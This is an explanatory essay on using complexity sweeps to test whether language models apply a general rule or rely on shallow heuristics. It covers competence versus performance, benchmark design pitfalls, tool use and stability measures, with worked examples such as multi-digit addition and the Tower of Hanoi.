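# Testing whether a model has mastered a rule by raising task complexity

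## What a complexity sweep tests and why it is used

A complexity sweep tests a language model on the same kind of problem at increasing sizes and records its accuracy at each size. Researchers use it to find out how the model arrives at its right answers. A language model learns to continue text by training on a very large body of it, and nobody programs its methods of arithmetic or logic by hand. When it solves a problem, it may be applying the general rule or using a shortcut that happens to work on the problems people usually pose. The two can be impossible to tell apart on small problems, but researchers hope that larger problems will show the difference. They count sustained accuracy as evidence for the rule and a breakdown in accuracy as evidence for the shortcut.

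Multi-digit addition is a good first example. In the school method, you work from right to left. In each column, you add the two digits, plus 1 if the previous column sent a carry, write down the last digit of the result, and carry 1 to the next column if the result is 10 or more. These steps don't depend on the length of the numbers, so a child who has learned them on two-digit sums has all the knowledge needed for twenty-digit sums.

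Addition problems form a *task family*, a set of problems that can all be solved with the same rule and differ only in their particulars and size. For addition, the rule is the column procedure. *Rule mastery* is the ability to apply the rule to any problem in the family, within the limits of available resources. The *complexity parameter* is the quantity that the tester raises from level to level, such as the number of digits in an addition problem, disks in a puzzle, or steps in a proof.

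A *shallow heuristic* is a procedure that gives right answers on many instances without applying the rule. The crudest one for addition is a memorised table. This works for short sums but is impractical for long ones, because there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers but about 81 quintillion pairs of ten-digit numbers. A subtler heuristic carries a 1 into a column only when the two digits immediately to the right add up to 10 or more by themselves, without counting any carry they received. On 157 + 248 it gives 305 instead of 405, because the tens digits add up to 9 and reach 10 only with the carry from the units column. The heuristic gets most short sums right because most of them contain no such chain of carries.

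Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made an early version of the argument for language models in *Faith and Fate*. As they enlarged multiplication problems, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list, the models' accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero. They attributed the drop to models matching patterns instead of applying rules, and to errors that compound from one step to the next.

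A *collapse* is a fall in accuracy to near zero, or to chance, over a narrow range of complexity. Researchers later used sweeps to look for collapses in *reasoning models*, language models trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. These models have an *output budget*, the number of tokens (pieces of text) they may produce in one answer, including their reasoning. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues allowed 64,000 tokens to two reasoning models of that year, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They still found that accuracy on four kinds of puzzle fell to near zero beyond a certain puzzle size.

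### Why one average score cannot settle the matter

Most benchmarks report a single number, the share of problems a model got right. A score of 93% on an even mix of two-digit and three-digit sums could come from a model that uses the carry shortcut on every sum, or from one that applies the full rule but makes an error in just under 3% of columns.

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) began with NLGraph, a benchmark in which one task is to find a path between two points in a network. On its hard category, the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 99% and 96%, while the non-reasoning models GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 scored 75% and 79%. Someone who saw only these scores could well conclude that the reasoning models had mastered path-finding.

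Rameshkumar and colleagues then measured how difficult the problems in the hard category were. They used *lookahead*, the number of rounds of outward search from the starting point needed to determine which first step is correct. The networks in this category have at least 26 points, but they are so densely linked that the expected lookahead is at most about 1.8. Rameshkumar and colleagues therefore wrote a program to generate networks with lookaheads from 2 up to 800, and the reasoning models' accuracy dropped abruptly on these. The 99% figure was accurate, but it was an average over problems that nearly all had small lookaheads, so it could not reveal the drop.

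Fixed benchmarks are also vulnerable to *data contamination*, the presence of test problems or close copies of them in a model's training text. A model can solve a contaminated problem by recalling the answer. Shojaee and colleagues point to a possible instance in the AIME, an American school mathematics contest that sets new questions every year. Human contestants did better on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, which suggests that the 2025 questions were, if anything, easier, yet the models did worse on them. The 2024 questions may have been in the training text, though a comparison of two contests is thin evidence and Shojaee and colleagues present this explanation only as a possibility.

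Both weaknesses reflect a more general problem. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) observe that plausible output does not reveal the process behind it, because surface statistics and a grasp of the instruction can lead to the same text. They addressed this by describing invented languages to five models, without examples, and choosing grammatical rules that run against the habits of ordinary text, so that familiar patterns favor the wrong answer. The models moved systematically toward the answers that the rules called for, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. A complexity sweep also aims to distinguish using a rule from repeating familiar patterns, but it does so by increasing the size of the task rather than by making the rules unfamiliar.

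A complexity sweep requires problems that a program can generate. For example, a program can draw two random thirty-digit numbers and compute their sum. This gives the tester a problem that almost certainly appears in no training text, along with its answer. The program can also make the numbers longer or shorter without changing the rule being tested. Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles over mathematics benchmarks for much the same reasons, and also because a simulator can check every move in a solution, so the tester learns where an attempt went wrong as well as whether it did.

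Generating new problems rules out recall of a particular answer. The model may still rely on a shortcut it learned from thousands of similar problems, which will keep working wherever the new problems resemble the old ones. The sweep therefore needs to include problems much larger than those common in training.

A complexity sweep is also useful in practice because a good average over everyday cases is weak evidence of how a model handles the rarer, more complex ones. Rameshkumar and colleagues measured the complexity of large real-world networks and collections of proofs, and found that most cases lie in the range where reasoning models succeed, with a long tail of cases beyond it.

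### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the reasoning behind the sweep has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The rule that defines a task family applies at every size.
2. A model that has mastered the rule should therefore stay accurate as the size grows.
3. Shallow heuristics fit the sizes common in training and fail beyond them.
4. So collapse reveals a heuristic, and stable accuracy reveals the rule.

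Premise 1 is true by definition if the tester has chosen the family well, but it becomes false when something besides size changes. In one of the puzzles that Shojaee and colleagues used, pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions. The boat holds two people for puzzles with two or three pairs, and three people for puzzles with more, so the four-pair puzzle is slightly different as well as larger. Premise 1 also doesn't specify how much work the rule takes. Adding two hundred-digit numbers requires no more knowledge than adding two two-digit numbers, but it takes fifty times as many column additions, and this extra work creates the problem with premise 2.

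Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and the best early evidence for it comes from an experiment in *Faith and Fate*. Dziri and colleagues gave GPT-3 additional training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, which covered nearly every problem up to a certain size except for a share held back for testing. The model was almost perfect on the held-back problems, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. The researchers also searched the training problems for the partial calculations that each test problem required, and found them far more often for the test problems that the model answered correctly. This is a correlation in one model from the early 2020s, but it is the pattern that premise 3 predicts.

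The premise that shortcuts fail on larger problems has exceptions. Dziri and colleagues identified one shortcut that never fails, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, however long they are. If a test scored only the last digit, a model using this shortcut would show perfectly stable accuracy even if it could not multiply at all. Other heuristics, such as the carry shortcut, do fail as size increases, but slowly. Outsiders can also seldom find out which sizes were common in a commercial model's training, so a tester who sees stable accuracy up to twenty digits may still be within the familiar range.

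The two halves of the conclusion therefore depend on different premises. Inferring from stable accuracy that the model has mastered the rule requires premise 3 to hold without exception over the sizes tested, and even then, more than one rule fits any finite set of right answers. Inferring from a collapse in accuracy that the model uses a heuristic attracts the headlines, and it requires premise 2, which has long been disputed.

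### Knowing a rule and managing to apply it

The dispute started in linguistics. Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) separated *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from *performance*, the use of that knowledge in actual situations. Performance depends on competence, but also on memory limits, distraction, wandering attention and error. For example, "The boy the girl the cat bit saw fell" follows the same rules of English as "The boy the girl saw fell," with one more clause inside, yet most listeners can't follow it. On Chomsky's account, they know the rules but lack the short-term memory to apply them here.

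Two years earlier, Miller and Chomsky (1963), in *Finitary Models of Language Users*, had made the point with arithmetic. A person may know the rules of arithmetic perfectly and still get many mental sums wrong. They compared two devices that behave identically. One stores the rules of arithmetic but has only enough computing space for some of the calculations the rules cover. The other has no general rules, and its designer built it to do exactly those calculations. If someone supplies a memory aid, such as paper, the first device improves at once without further instruction, while the second needs a redesign before it can handle any new case.

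They also stated the claim formally for sentences. A device that stores a grammar and has computing space measured by *m* can analyse sentences in which phrases of the same type are nested up to *m* deep, but it fails on deeper nesting. More space raises *m* without changing the stored grammar. This is a problem for the standard reading of a sweep, because a device with a complete rule and a fixed memory will still show a sharp drop in accuracy as depth increases. Someone who plotted that drop would, by premise 2, wrongly conclude that the device lacked the rule.

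Someone who follows a rule can fail because of limited space, but can also fail through a slip. In *Competence vs. Performance*, a 2007 discussion on a mailing list for linguists, a contributor gives the example of forgetting to carry and reporting 87 + 24 as 101. The error doesn't show ignorance of addition, because the person knows what a correct sum would be and would accept 111 as soon as somebody pointed it out.

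Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction between performance and competence to artificial systems. He notes that psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to ask whether a subject failed because it lacked knowledge or because something kept it from showing that knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they do know something about gravity and drop toys because their hands are clumsy. In other cases, the failure remains after the obstacle is removed. A chimpanzee cannot form the sounds of English, so researchers raised one with sign language. It still failed to acquire the grammar, which made the failure look much more like a real lack of ability.

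Firestone wanted the same discipline in tests of machines. His cases come mainly from image recognition. Some networks confidently label certain patterns of visual noise as a crossword puzzle, which is less strange given that they must pick from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restriction, people agreed with the network's choice more often than expected by chance. Firestone accepts another failure as a deep difference between people and machines. Nine networks of a common type learned to judge whether two shapes touch, but stayed at or near chance in judging whether two shapes are the same. The labels were equally simple for people and machines, and blurred human eyesight could not explain why people did better.

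When accuracy collapses at forty digits, anyone running a sweep can list the obstacles that could have stopped a model that knew the rule, remove them, and run the level again. The first to check is the output budget, since a model that writes out every column needs more tokens for every extra digit. The form of the task also matters. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that a task's auxiliary demands can mask what a model is capable of, and an awkward answer format could be one such demand. Fairness also requires testing people and machines under the same conditions. Few adults could add two forty-digit numbers in their heads, but this doesn't show that they never learned to add.

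### The objection that competence explains nothing

If every failure can be blamed on memory or attention, nothing can count against the claim that a system knows the rule. Christiansen (1992) pressed this objection against Chomsky in *The (Non)Necessity of Recursion in Natural Language Processing*. He argued that grammatical theory takes its evidence from speakers' judgments about sentences. When experiments on how people process language contradict the theory, its defenders blame performance and leave the account of competence unchanged, so no observation can refute it. His doctoral thesis, *Infinite Languages, Finite Minds* (1994), adds a charge of circularity, because the theory rests on speakers' judgments but is also used to decide which of those judgments reflect competence and which to discard. Dupre (2022), in *Realism and Observation*, defends the distinction between competence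 and performance but agrees that a theory of competence must provide a way to tell which observations reflect each.

The objection applies equally to language models. If a defender explains every collapse by saying that the model knew the rule but something got in the way, no sweep could disprove the claim.

Miller and Chomsky's two devices suggest an answer, since they behave differently when given help. Christiansen reports a defence by Pulman, who argues that pen and paper or practice make people better at sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, but not at strings of words that break the rules of grammar. Christiansen does not accept the inference. In his thesis he attributes the improvement after training to general reasoning, which he thinks reveals nothing about an unlimited competence specific to language. That may be a serious reply for a theory of the human language faculty,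 but it has less force against a complexity sweep. If extra writing space lets a model add forty-digit numbers that it previously got wrong, then the model can apply the rule given adequate resources. Rule mastery means only that here, so it hardly matters which of its faculties the model uses.

Christiansen also argued that the distinction between competence and performance does not apply to neural networks, because what a network has learned is inseparable from how it processes its input. This argument applies directly to language models, which are neural networks. It seems right about the inside of the network, but a tester can still vary the output limit, the wording of the problem and whether the model may write out intermediate steps, all without changing the network.

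The claim that a model has mastered a rule, and fails on larger tasks only because of some obstacle, should be testable. Whoever makes it should name the obstacle, state the task size at which it should make performance collapse, and predict that the collapse will move to larger sizes once the obstacle is removed. If the collapse stays at the same size, the obstacle doesn't explain it.

Dziri and colleagues ran something close to this test when they let models write out the intermediate steps of a calculation. Prompted models did better with the steps than without them, but the gain disappeared as the problems grew. GPT-3 failed on problems larger than its training problems even after training on fully worked examples. Judged by how much this memory aid helped, these 2023 models resembled the device built only for small cases. The researchers acknowledge that a different way of laying out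 the steps might have helped more.

### The curves to expect

It helps to know in advance how each kind of solver's results would look on a graph. The table gives the expected percentage of correct sums for five idealised solvers, assuming that every digit is drawn at random from 0 to 9 and that slips occur independently in each column.

| Solver | 2 digits | 5 digits | 10 digits | 20 digits | 50 digits | 100 digits |
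|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the rule perfectly | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Applies the rule, slips in one column out of 200 | 99 | 98 | 95 | 90 | 78 | 61 |
| Applies the rule, has space for 30 columns | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the carry shortcut | 96 | 83 | 65 | 40 | 9 | 1 |
| Uses a memorised table of sums up to three digits | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Premise 2 describes an ideal rule-follower, whose accuracy stays flat as the numbers get longer. If a rule-follower sometimes slips, its accuracy falls gradually, because each extra column adds a chance of error and a single error makes the answer wrong. With a low slip rate, accuracy is still fairly high at a hundred digits.

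A model that has memorised a table of answers scores perfectly up to the highest complexity the table covers, then fails. A model that follows the rule but runs out of working space also collapses, though at a higher complexity, and the two drops look the same on a graph. Giving the model more space helps tell them apart, because it shifts the collapse only for the model that follows the rule.

The carry shortcut is a heuristic, but its accuracy declines smoothly as sums get longer, and a rule-follower who slipped in about one column out of 21 would produce nearly the same curve. The two differ in which sums they get wrong. The shortcut fails every time on any sum in which a column adding up to exactly 9 receives a carry, while random slips affect different sums from one attempt to the next. A tester who suspects this shortcut can therefore write three-digit sums that all contain such a column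 and hundred-digit sums that contain none. The shortcut would get all the short sums wrong and all the long ones right, while the rule-follower would get most of the short sums right and nearly all of the long ones wrong.

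## Choosing the task, the scale of complexity and the test conditions

The five curves above rest on the assumptions that every answer is graded accurately and that only the length of the sums changes from level to level. Both conditions are easy to meet for addition, but most other task families need more care.

### A rule with an exact checker

The first step is to choose a rule whose results a program can check exactly. For addition, the program compares the model's answer with the correct sum. Many puzzles have several correct answers, so checking against one stored solution would mark some right answers wrong. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates problems for 44 tasks, from sorting to Sudoku. For the puzzles, it also runs a solver, which searches the possibilities systematically and either confirms that there is one solution or lists them all. One task is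 to place *n* queens on an *n* × *n* chessboard so that none attacks another. The ordinary 8 × 8 board has 92 such arrangements, and a model gets credit for any of them.

A checker can also be too lenient. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on algebra problems and accepted any answer within 0.5% of the true value. With that tolerance, an answer to a product of two eight-digit numbers can pass when only the first two or three of its about sixteen digits are right. Two small models, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 100% on these products. The tolerance may be part of the reason, because a model that estimates well would pass without being able to multiply.

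### Six meanings of complexity

The next choice is the complexity parameter. Researchers use the word "complexity" for at least six different things:

- **Input length:** the size of the problem as written.
- **Number of steps:** how many operations the rule requires.
- **Nesting depth:** how many layers of the problem sit inside one another.
- **Branching:** how many options are open at each step.
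- **Working memory:** how many intermediate results the solver must hold at once.
- **Computational complexity class:** how fast the work grows as the input gets larger.

Longer sums raise the first two together and leave branching and working memory almost unchanged. Other task families combine them differently, and two well-known puzzles show how much one can rise without the others.

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and *n* disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must transfer the whole stack to another peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player must first move the other *n* − 1 disks to the spare peg. Then the largest disk moves once, and the other *n* − 1 move back on top of it. The minimum number of moves is therefore T(*n*) = 2T(*n* − 1) + 1. Since T(1) = 1, this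 gives T(*n*) = 2^*n* − 1, which is 7 moves for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

None of these moves requires a search. On every odd-numbered move, the smallest disk moves to the next peg, always going around the pegs in the same direction. On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A player who knows this and the starting direction only has to repeat these two steps until the puzzle is solved.

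River Crossing has a much shorter solution. In one version, three actors and their three agents must cross in a boat that holds two people, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The shortest solution takes 11 crossings, but it's hard to see which crossing should come next. The first boat could carry any one of the six people or any of 15 combinations of two, which gives 21 possible crossings, and some of the legal ones are dead ends. Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, count up to 175 possible crossings with five actor-agent pairs. Checking whether a crossing is legal also requires checking everyone on both banks, whereas the legality of a Hanoi move depends only on the top disks of two pegs.

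*Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact* (2025) sets out the usual measure of search effort, *b*^*m*, where *b* is the number of options at each step and *m* is the number of steps. Two options at each of 11 crossings make 2,048 sequences, although a solver that remembers the positions it has seen can skip most of them. The ten-disk tower takes 93 times as many moves as the three-pair crossing, but a newcomer who knows neither solution has more to figure out at each step of the crossing.

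For the same reason, a tester should not compare puzzles by their size parameter. Shojaee and colleagues also used a puzzle in which two groups of *n* checkers swap places, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. At *n* = 10, this puzzle takes 120 moves, while the Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023. In some task families, larger problems are easier. Srivastava and colleagues tested cryptarithmetic, in which the solver works out which digit each letter in a written sum stands for. One open model's accuracy rose from 78% to 90% as the words got longer, perhaps because longer words contain more clues.

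### Grading tasks by the growth of the work

Computer scientists describe complexity by how an algorithm's work grows with the input size N. In an O(N) algorithm, the work grows roughly in proportion to N. With O(N²), doubling the input about quadruples the work, and with O(2^N), each additional item doubles it.

Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) used this scale for SCYLLA, the benchmark in *Quantifying Generalization Complexity for Large Language Models*. The lowest level has O(N) tasks, such as finding the smallest number in a list. The levels above it progress from sorting and finding two numbers with a given sum to finding three such numbers, then four. The highest level, O(2^N), includes finding a subset of any size with a given sum and planning the shortest round trip. The researchers kept list lengths within a similar range at every level. If a benchmark makes the input longer and the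 task harder at the same time, nobody can tell which change caused a drop in performance.

Qi and colleagues also compared familiar problems with unfamiliar ones. They couldn't inspect the training text, so they asked each model to write thousands of example problems and treated the numbers in them, mostly below 100, as familiar. The unfamiliar problems used other numbers up to 9,999. For many models, the gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar problems widened as the tasks got harder, peaked at a level they call the *critical complexity*, and narrowed again when the model failed at both. The gap tended to peak at a higher level of complexity for larger models. Each model's score was its accuracy on unfamiliar problems minus the gap. The best of the 28 models, an early reasoning model called o1-mini, scored 1.00 on the lowest level and 0.68 on the highest, where GPT-4o scored 0.24.

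Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to reliance on memorisation, but the unfamiliar numbers were also longer, so part of it may come from harder arithmetic. Their scale is also a problem because a complexity class describes how work grows with the length of the list, and their lists typically had only 4 to 16 numbers. For a list of four, 2^N is only 16, while N³ is 64.

Class labels are also easy to get wrong. Srivastava and colleagues classify the Tower of Hanoi as "NP-complete," a class of problems whose solutions are quick to check but which nobody knows how to solve quickly in general. The puzzle doesn't belong there because, although its solution is long, a known method produces it without search.

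In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a task's complexity class predicts how many tokens a model writes to solve it. They gave five open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, 12 tasks on lists of 10 to 100 items, without tools. The rank correlation between complexity class and tokens written, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation, was only between 0.01 and 0.21. With lists of 80 numbers, one model needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy on sorting than on finding a subset with a given sum, although sorting belongs to a far lower class. Wu and colleagues suggest that sorting takes more tokens because the answer is long and errors spread through it, whereas a model can often find a subset by trying a few promising candidates. Complexity classes also usually describe the hardest cases of a problem, and randomly chosen cases are seldom that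 hard.

Wu and colleagues propose measuring effort directly. They let a model reason for up to 16,000 tokens, cut its reasoning off at 1,000 tokens, 2,000 and so on, and make it answer at each point. They then plot accuracy against the logarithm of the token budget, and the task's score is the share of the graph above the curve. A task the model always solves within 1,000 tokens scores 0, and one it never solves scores 1. If the model starts to succeed at 4,000 tokens, the task scores about 0.5, because 4,000 is halfway between 1,000 and 16,000 on a logarithmic scale.

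The five models ranked the tasks similarly, with an average correlation of 0.83, though simply counting the reasoning tokens did just as well, at 0.84. On 200 mathematics problems from the DeepMath collection, the measure had almost no correlation (between −0.11 and 0.00) with GPT-4o's estimates of how hard people find the problems. GPT-4o had made these estimates by following guidelines meant to reflect human difficulty.

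A tester who orders the levels by human difficulty may therefore get a curve with no trend. Ordering them by model effort would almost guarantee that accuracy falls along the scale, because that measure is calculated from accuracy. A better scale is a count that follows from the rule, such as the number of columns in a sum or moves in the shortest solution.

### Raising one thing at a time

Patil and colleagues tried to separate the kinds of complexity within algebra. Their generator has nine settings, and each series of problems raises one while the other eight stay at their minimum. The table shows the results for the seven models, all older and instruction-tuned.

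| What rises | Range tested | Where accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols in the expression | 5 to 751 | Above 201 in all models |
| Nesting depth | 1 to 8 | From depth 5; only one model above 0% at depth 8 |
| Products to work out and add up | 2 to 200 | All at 100% up to 12, all at 0% by 30 |
| Operations inside each of two branches | 0 to 30 | From 3 in the weakest model; 20% or less in all from 12 |
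| Identical numbers to add | 5 to 300 | From 25 in the weakest model; never in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Steps that each depend on the last | 1 to 12 | From 5 in the weakest models; 0% in all at 12 |
| Digits in each factor of a product | 1 to 15 | From 4 in the weaker models; 0% in all at 15 |
| Difficulty of the operation | Negation to powers | Hardly at all |
| Number of ways to solve the problem | 1 to 4 or more | No steady trend |

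These profiles are more informative than an average. Llama 3 8B handled as many parallel products as the other models but was the first to fail when each branch contained several operations. As a control for the series with identical numbers, Patil and colleagues paired each problem with another that leads to the same result without any counting. If a model solves the second but fails the first, its difficulty is with counting rather than arithmetic.

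Patil and colleagues acknowledge that the nine settings are not fully independent. A sum of 30 products contains 59 operations, so adding products also adds steps. Two of the other series, nested expressions and chains of dependent steps, overlap almost completely. The nested expressions have the form 3 + 7 × (6 + 5 × (…)), so a solver who starts from the innermost bracket carries a single running result outward, as in a chain of dependent steps.

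The paper concludes from the products series that transformers, the type of network behind these models, have a fixed limit on working memory that extra size cannot lift. This goes beyond the evidence, because a solver can add each product to a running total, which requires holding very few numbers at once, and none of the seven models was tested as a long-reasoning model. The paper also reports scores of 17% and 67%, which are impossible with its stated 50 problems per level. GPT-4o Mini fell from 100% on chains of four steps to 0% on chains of five, and such an abrupt drop is a reason to inspect the problems and the checker before drawing conclusions about the model.

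*X-RAY* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) divides complexity differently, into the number of conditions to satisfy at once, nesting depth, how much the conditions share variables, and the length of the shortest chain of dependent steps. Adding conditions did not always make a problem harder. In one example, models counted the numbers below a limit that are divisible by 3 and contain only prime digits. Later versions also required the digits to have a prime sum, and then to be in non-decreasing order as well. The reasoning model o4-mini remained accurate, and GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall steadily, apparently because the new conditions only filter a list of candidates. In a problem about covering amounts with postage stamps, by contrast, adding a variable, such as a third kind of stamp, changes the search itself, and both models succeeded over a narrower range.

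### Making sure that every problem has a solution

Raising the complexity parameter can make a solvable puzzle impossible. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), N pairs can complete River Crossing in a boat with *k* places only if *k* is at least 4 or N is at most 2*k* − 1. A boat with three places can therefore take five pairs across but not six. If every puzzle at a level is impossible, the model scores 0%, which looks like a collapse in the model's ability. This mistake has occurred in a real study. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) avoids the problem by using only the Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution at every size.

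For other task families, the generator can run a solver and discard the problems that fail, as Srivastava and colleagues do. But this can change the difficulty of the remaining set. One of the puzzles Mannem and colleagues used was Block World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks. Their complexity parameter was the number of blocks. They trained a small language model on puzzles with one to seven blocks. It solved 97% of held-back puzzles in that range and 81% of puzzles with eight to ten blocks, which they took as a sign that it had generalised the rule.

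The paper's own puzzle and move counts weaken this reading. Ten-block puzzles needed slightly fewer moves than the seven-block puzzles in the training range. The shortest solution averaged 9.1 moves with seven blocks, 9.2 with eight and 8.4 with ten. The filter is a likely cause, because for each size the generator produced 300 candidates and kept the first 100 that a search with limited effort could solve, which favours puzzles with short solutions. The model did cope with more blocks, but the result is little evidence of how it handles longer solutions. Testers can catch this problem by measuring the number of steps at each level after filtering.

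### Blocking shortcuts with deliberately limited solvers

Even when a problem is solvable and has an exact checker, a model may be able to solve it with a shortcut instead of the rule. One way to find out is to program the suspected shortcut and run it on the test before testing any model. If the shortcut scores well, the problems need changing.

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, built a benchmark around such checks. Its problems concern a hidden Boolean circuit, a formula that turns a row of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. The model has to recover the formula one term at a time:

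1. The program draws a secret sequence of terms. Each term has its own switch and three of 12 data bits, and equals 1 only if the switch and all three bits are 1.
2. For each row of data, the program counts how many terms equal 1. The row's label is 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even.
3. At depth *g*, the model receives the first *g* terms and 32 labelled rows. It must name the three data bits of the next term, for which there are 220 possibilities.
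4. In all 32 rows, the next term's switch is on and every later switch is off. The earlier switches are on or off at random.

The label therefore mixes the value the model needs with the combined value of the terms it already knows:

label = mask ⊕ signal

The *signal* is the value of the next term. The *mask* is 1 if an odd number of earlier terms equal 1 in that row, and 0 otherwise. The operation ⊕ gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

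Suppose there are two earlier terms, one using data bits 1, 4 and 7 and the other using bits 2, 4 and 9. In some row both switches are on, and every data bit is 1 except bits 2 and 11. The first term equals 1 and the second equals 0, so the mask is 1. If the label is 0, the signal must be 1, so all three bits of the next term are 1 in this row. This rules out bits 2 and 11. The solver repeats this for other rows, crossing out more bits until only three remain.

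The method is the same at every depth, but the work increases with depth. About half of the earlier switches are on in each row, so a solver has to evaluate roughly 240 terms at depth 15, 2,000 at depth 127 and 4,100 at depth 255. A single mistake in a row flips the inferred signal and can rule out a correct bit.

To check for shortcuts, Koplow and colleagues wrote one solver with all the information and three with some of it missing. The first limited solver was given the earlier terms but not the rows, and it could do no better than chance, 1 in 220, because the program draws each term independently. The second was given the rows without the earlier terms, so the mask made each label close to a coin flip. The third was given only part of the information. Koplow and colleagues could prove that the mask hides the signal in any single row, but all 32 rows share the same hidden terms, and a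 solver might use patterns across them. They therefore ran the solvers on 2,000 circuits at each depth. From depth 31 onward, none of the limited solvers could do the task, while the solver with full information still succeeded.

Below depth 31, partial information is sometimes enough to answer correctly, so a good score is weaker evidence that a model combined all the information it was given. The check also covers only the shortcuts that someone thought to program. Still, few benchmarks include a comparable demonstration that particular shortcuts fail.

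### Fixing the output budget and the tools

A model can't give a solution longer than its output budget. Srivastava and colleagues estimate about 12 tokens for each Hanoi move, so the solution takes 3,060 tokens for eight disks and 12,276 for ten, not counting any reasoning. They shrink a problem until its estimated length is at most 85% of the model's limit. This is fair to each model, but models with different limits may then get problems of different sizes, so their averages are not directly comparable. It's safer to compare them only at sizes they all attempted.

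Tools matter at least as much, because a model that can run code may write a short program that applies the rule and have the computer carry out every step. Koplow and colleagues measured the difference with two leading models, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8, at high reasoning effort. They scored *next-step accuracy*, the share of problems in which the model named the next term exactly. The model always received the correct earlier terms, so a mistake on one term could not affect later ones.

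| Depth | Sol 5.6, no tools | Sol 5.6, code execution | Opus 4.8, no tools | Opus 4.8, code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Without tools, both models' accuracy fell to near chance at the two greater depths. All of those requests ran to completion, so failed requests don't explain the drop. With code execution, neither model showed this drop. At depth 255, Sol was 88% accurate even if the four requests that ended in server errors count as wrong answers. Three depths are too few to show where the drop began.

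Koplow and colleagues also asked whether the benefit came from running the code or from writing it. They let two smaller models solve a problem at depth 31 with tools, left the successful program in view, and then gave them the next problem without code execution, so the models had to carry out the program's steps themselves. Both models stayed near chance, at 0.4% or less, even when they could revise their answers three times.

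This is the kind of test that Miller and Chomsky's two devices call for. It removes the named obstacle, the burden of carrying out thousands of small operations in text, and the collapse no longer appears anywhere in the tested range. Sol and Opus could evidently state the rule as a working program, which is good evidence of rule mastery if the available resources include an interpreter. The tool-free scores measure whether the models can carry out the rule unaided, so a report of either result needs to state which condition it used. The main results table of BeyondBench lists tool-assisted results for the GPT-5 models alongside those for other models. Without tools, GPT-5's overall accuracy dropped by about 17% and that of the smaller GPT-5-nano by 44%.

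### A design checklist

1. Write down the rule, and use a checker that accepts every correct answer and nothing else.
2. Choose one complexity parameter, and calculate how input length, steps, branching and working memory change with it.
3. Confirm with a solver or a proof that every problem has a solution, then measure the levels again after discarding any problems.
4. Program the likely shortcuts, run them on the test, and begin the main comparison at sizes where they fail.
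5. Add control problems that keep the arithmetic but remove the suspected difficulty.
6. Calculate the length of the shortest full answer at each level, and leave ample room for reasoning.
7. Run the sweep with and without code execution if possible, and report the two separately.
8. Fix the wording, the settings and the number of problems per level before looking at any results.

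## Measuring accuracy and three kinds of stability

A finished sweep produces a list of right and wrong marks, each for one run of the model on one problem at one level of complexity. From these marks, the tester can calculate overall accuracy and measure three kinds of stability: how accuracy changes from level to level, how much it differs between problems at the same level, and how often the result changes when the model gets the identical problem again. A model can be stable in one of these ways and unstable in another.

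### Stability across levels

*Stability across levels* is how little accuracy changes as complexity rises. The simplest measure is the *range*, the highest accuracy at any level minus the lowest. Another is the *slope* of the straight line that best fits the results:

slope = Σ(*k* − mean *k*)(P*ₖ* − mean P) / Σ(*k* − mean *k*)²

Here *k* is the level number and P*ₖ* is the accuracy at that level. The table applies both measures to three invented models, one of which guesses at yes-or-no questions.

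| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average | Range | Slope per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 81 | 79 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 2 | −0.1 |
| Model B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 80 | 70 | −17 |
| Guesser | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Models A and B have the same average accuracy, but Model B solves everything up to level 3 and then fails increasingly often. Model A gets about a fifth of the problems wrong even at the easiest level, perhaps because it uses a shortcut that fails on a fifth of problems of any size. The guesser is the most stable of the three, so stability is hard to interpret without accuracy. The slope can mislead too. Model B's slope is a drop of 17 points per level, but its accuracy actually fell by 0, 0, 30 and 40 points from one level to the next. A report should therefore give the accuracy at every level and use the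 range and slope only as summaries.

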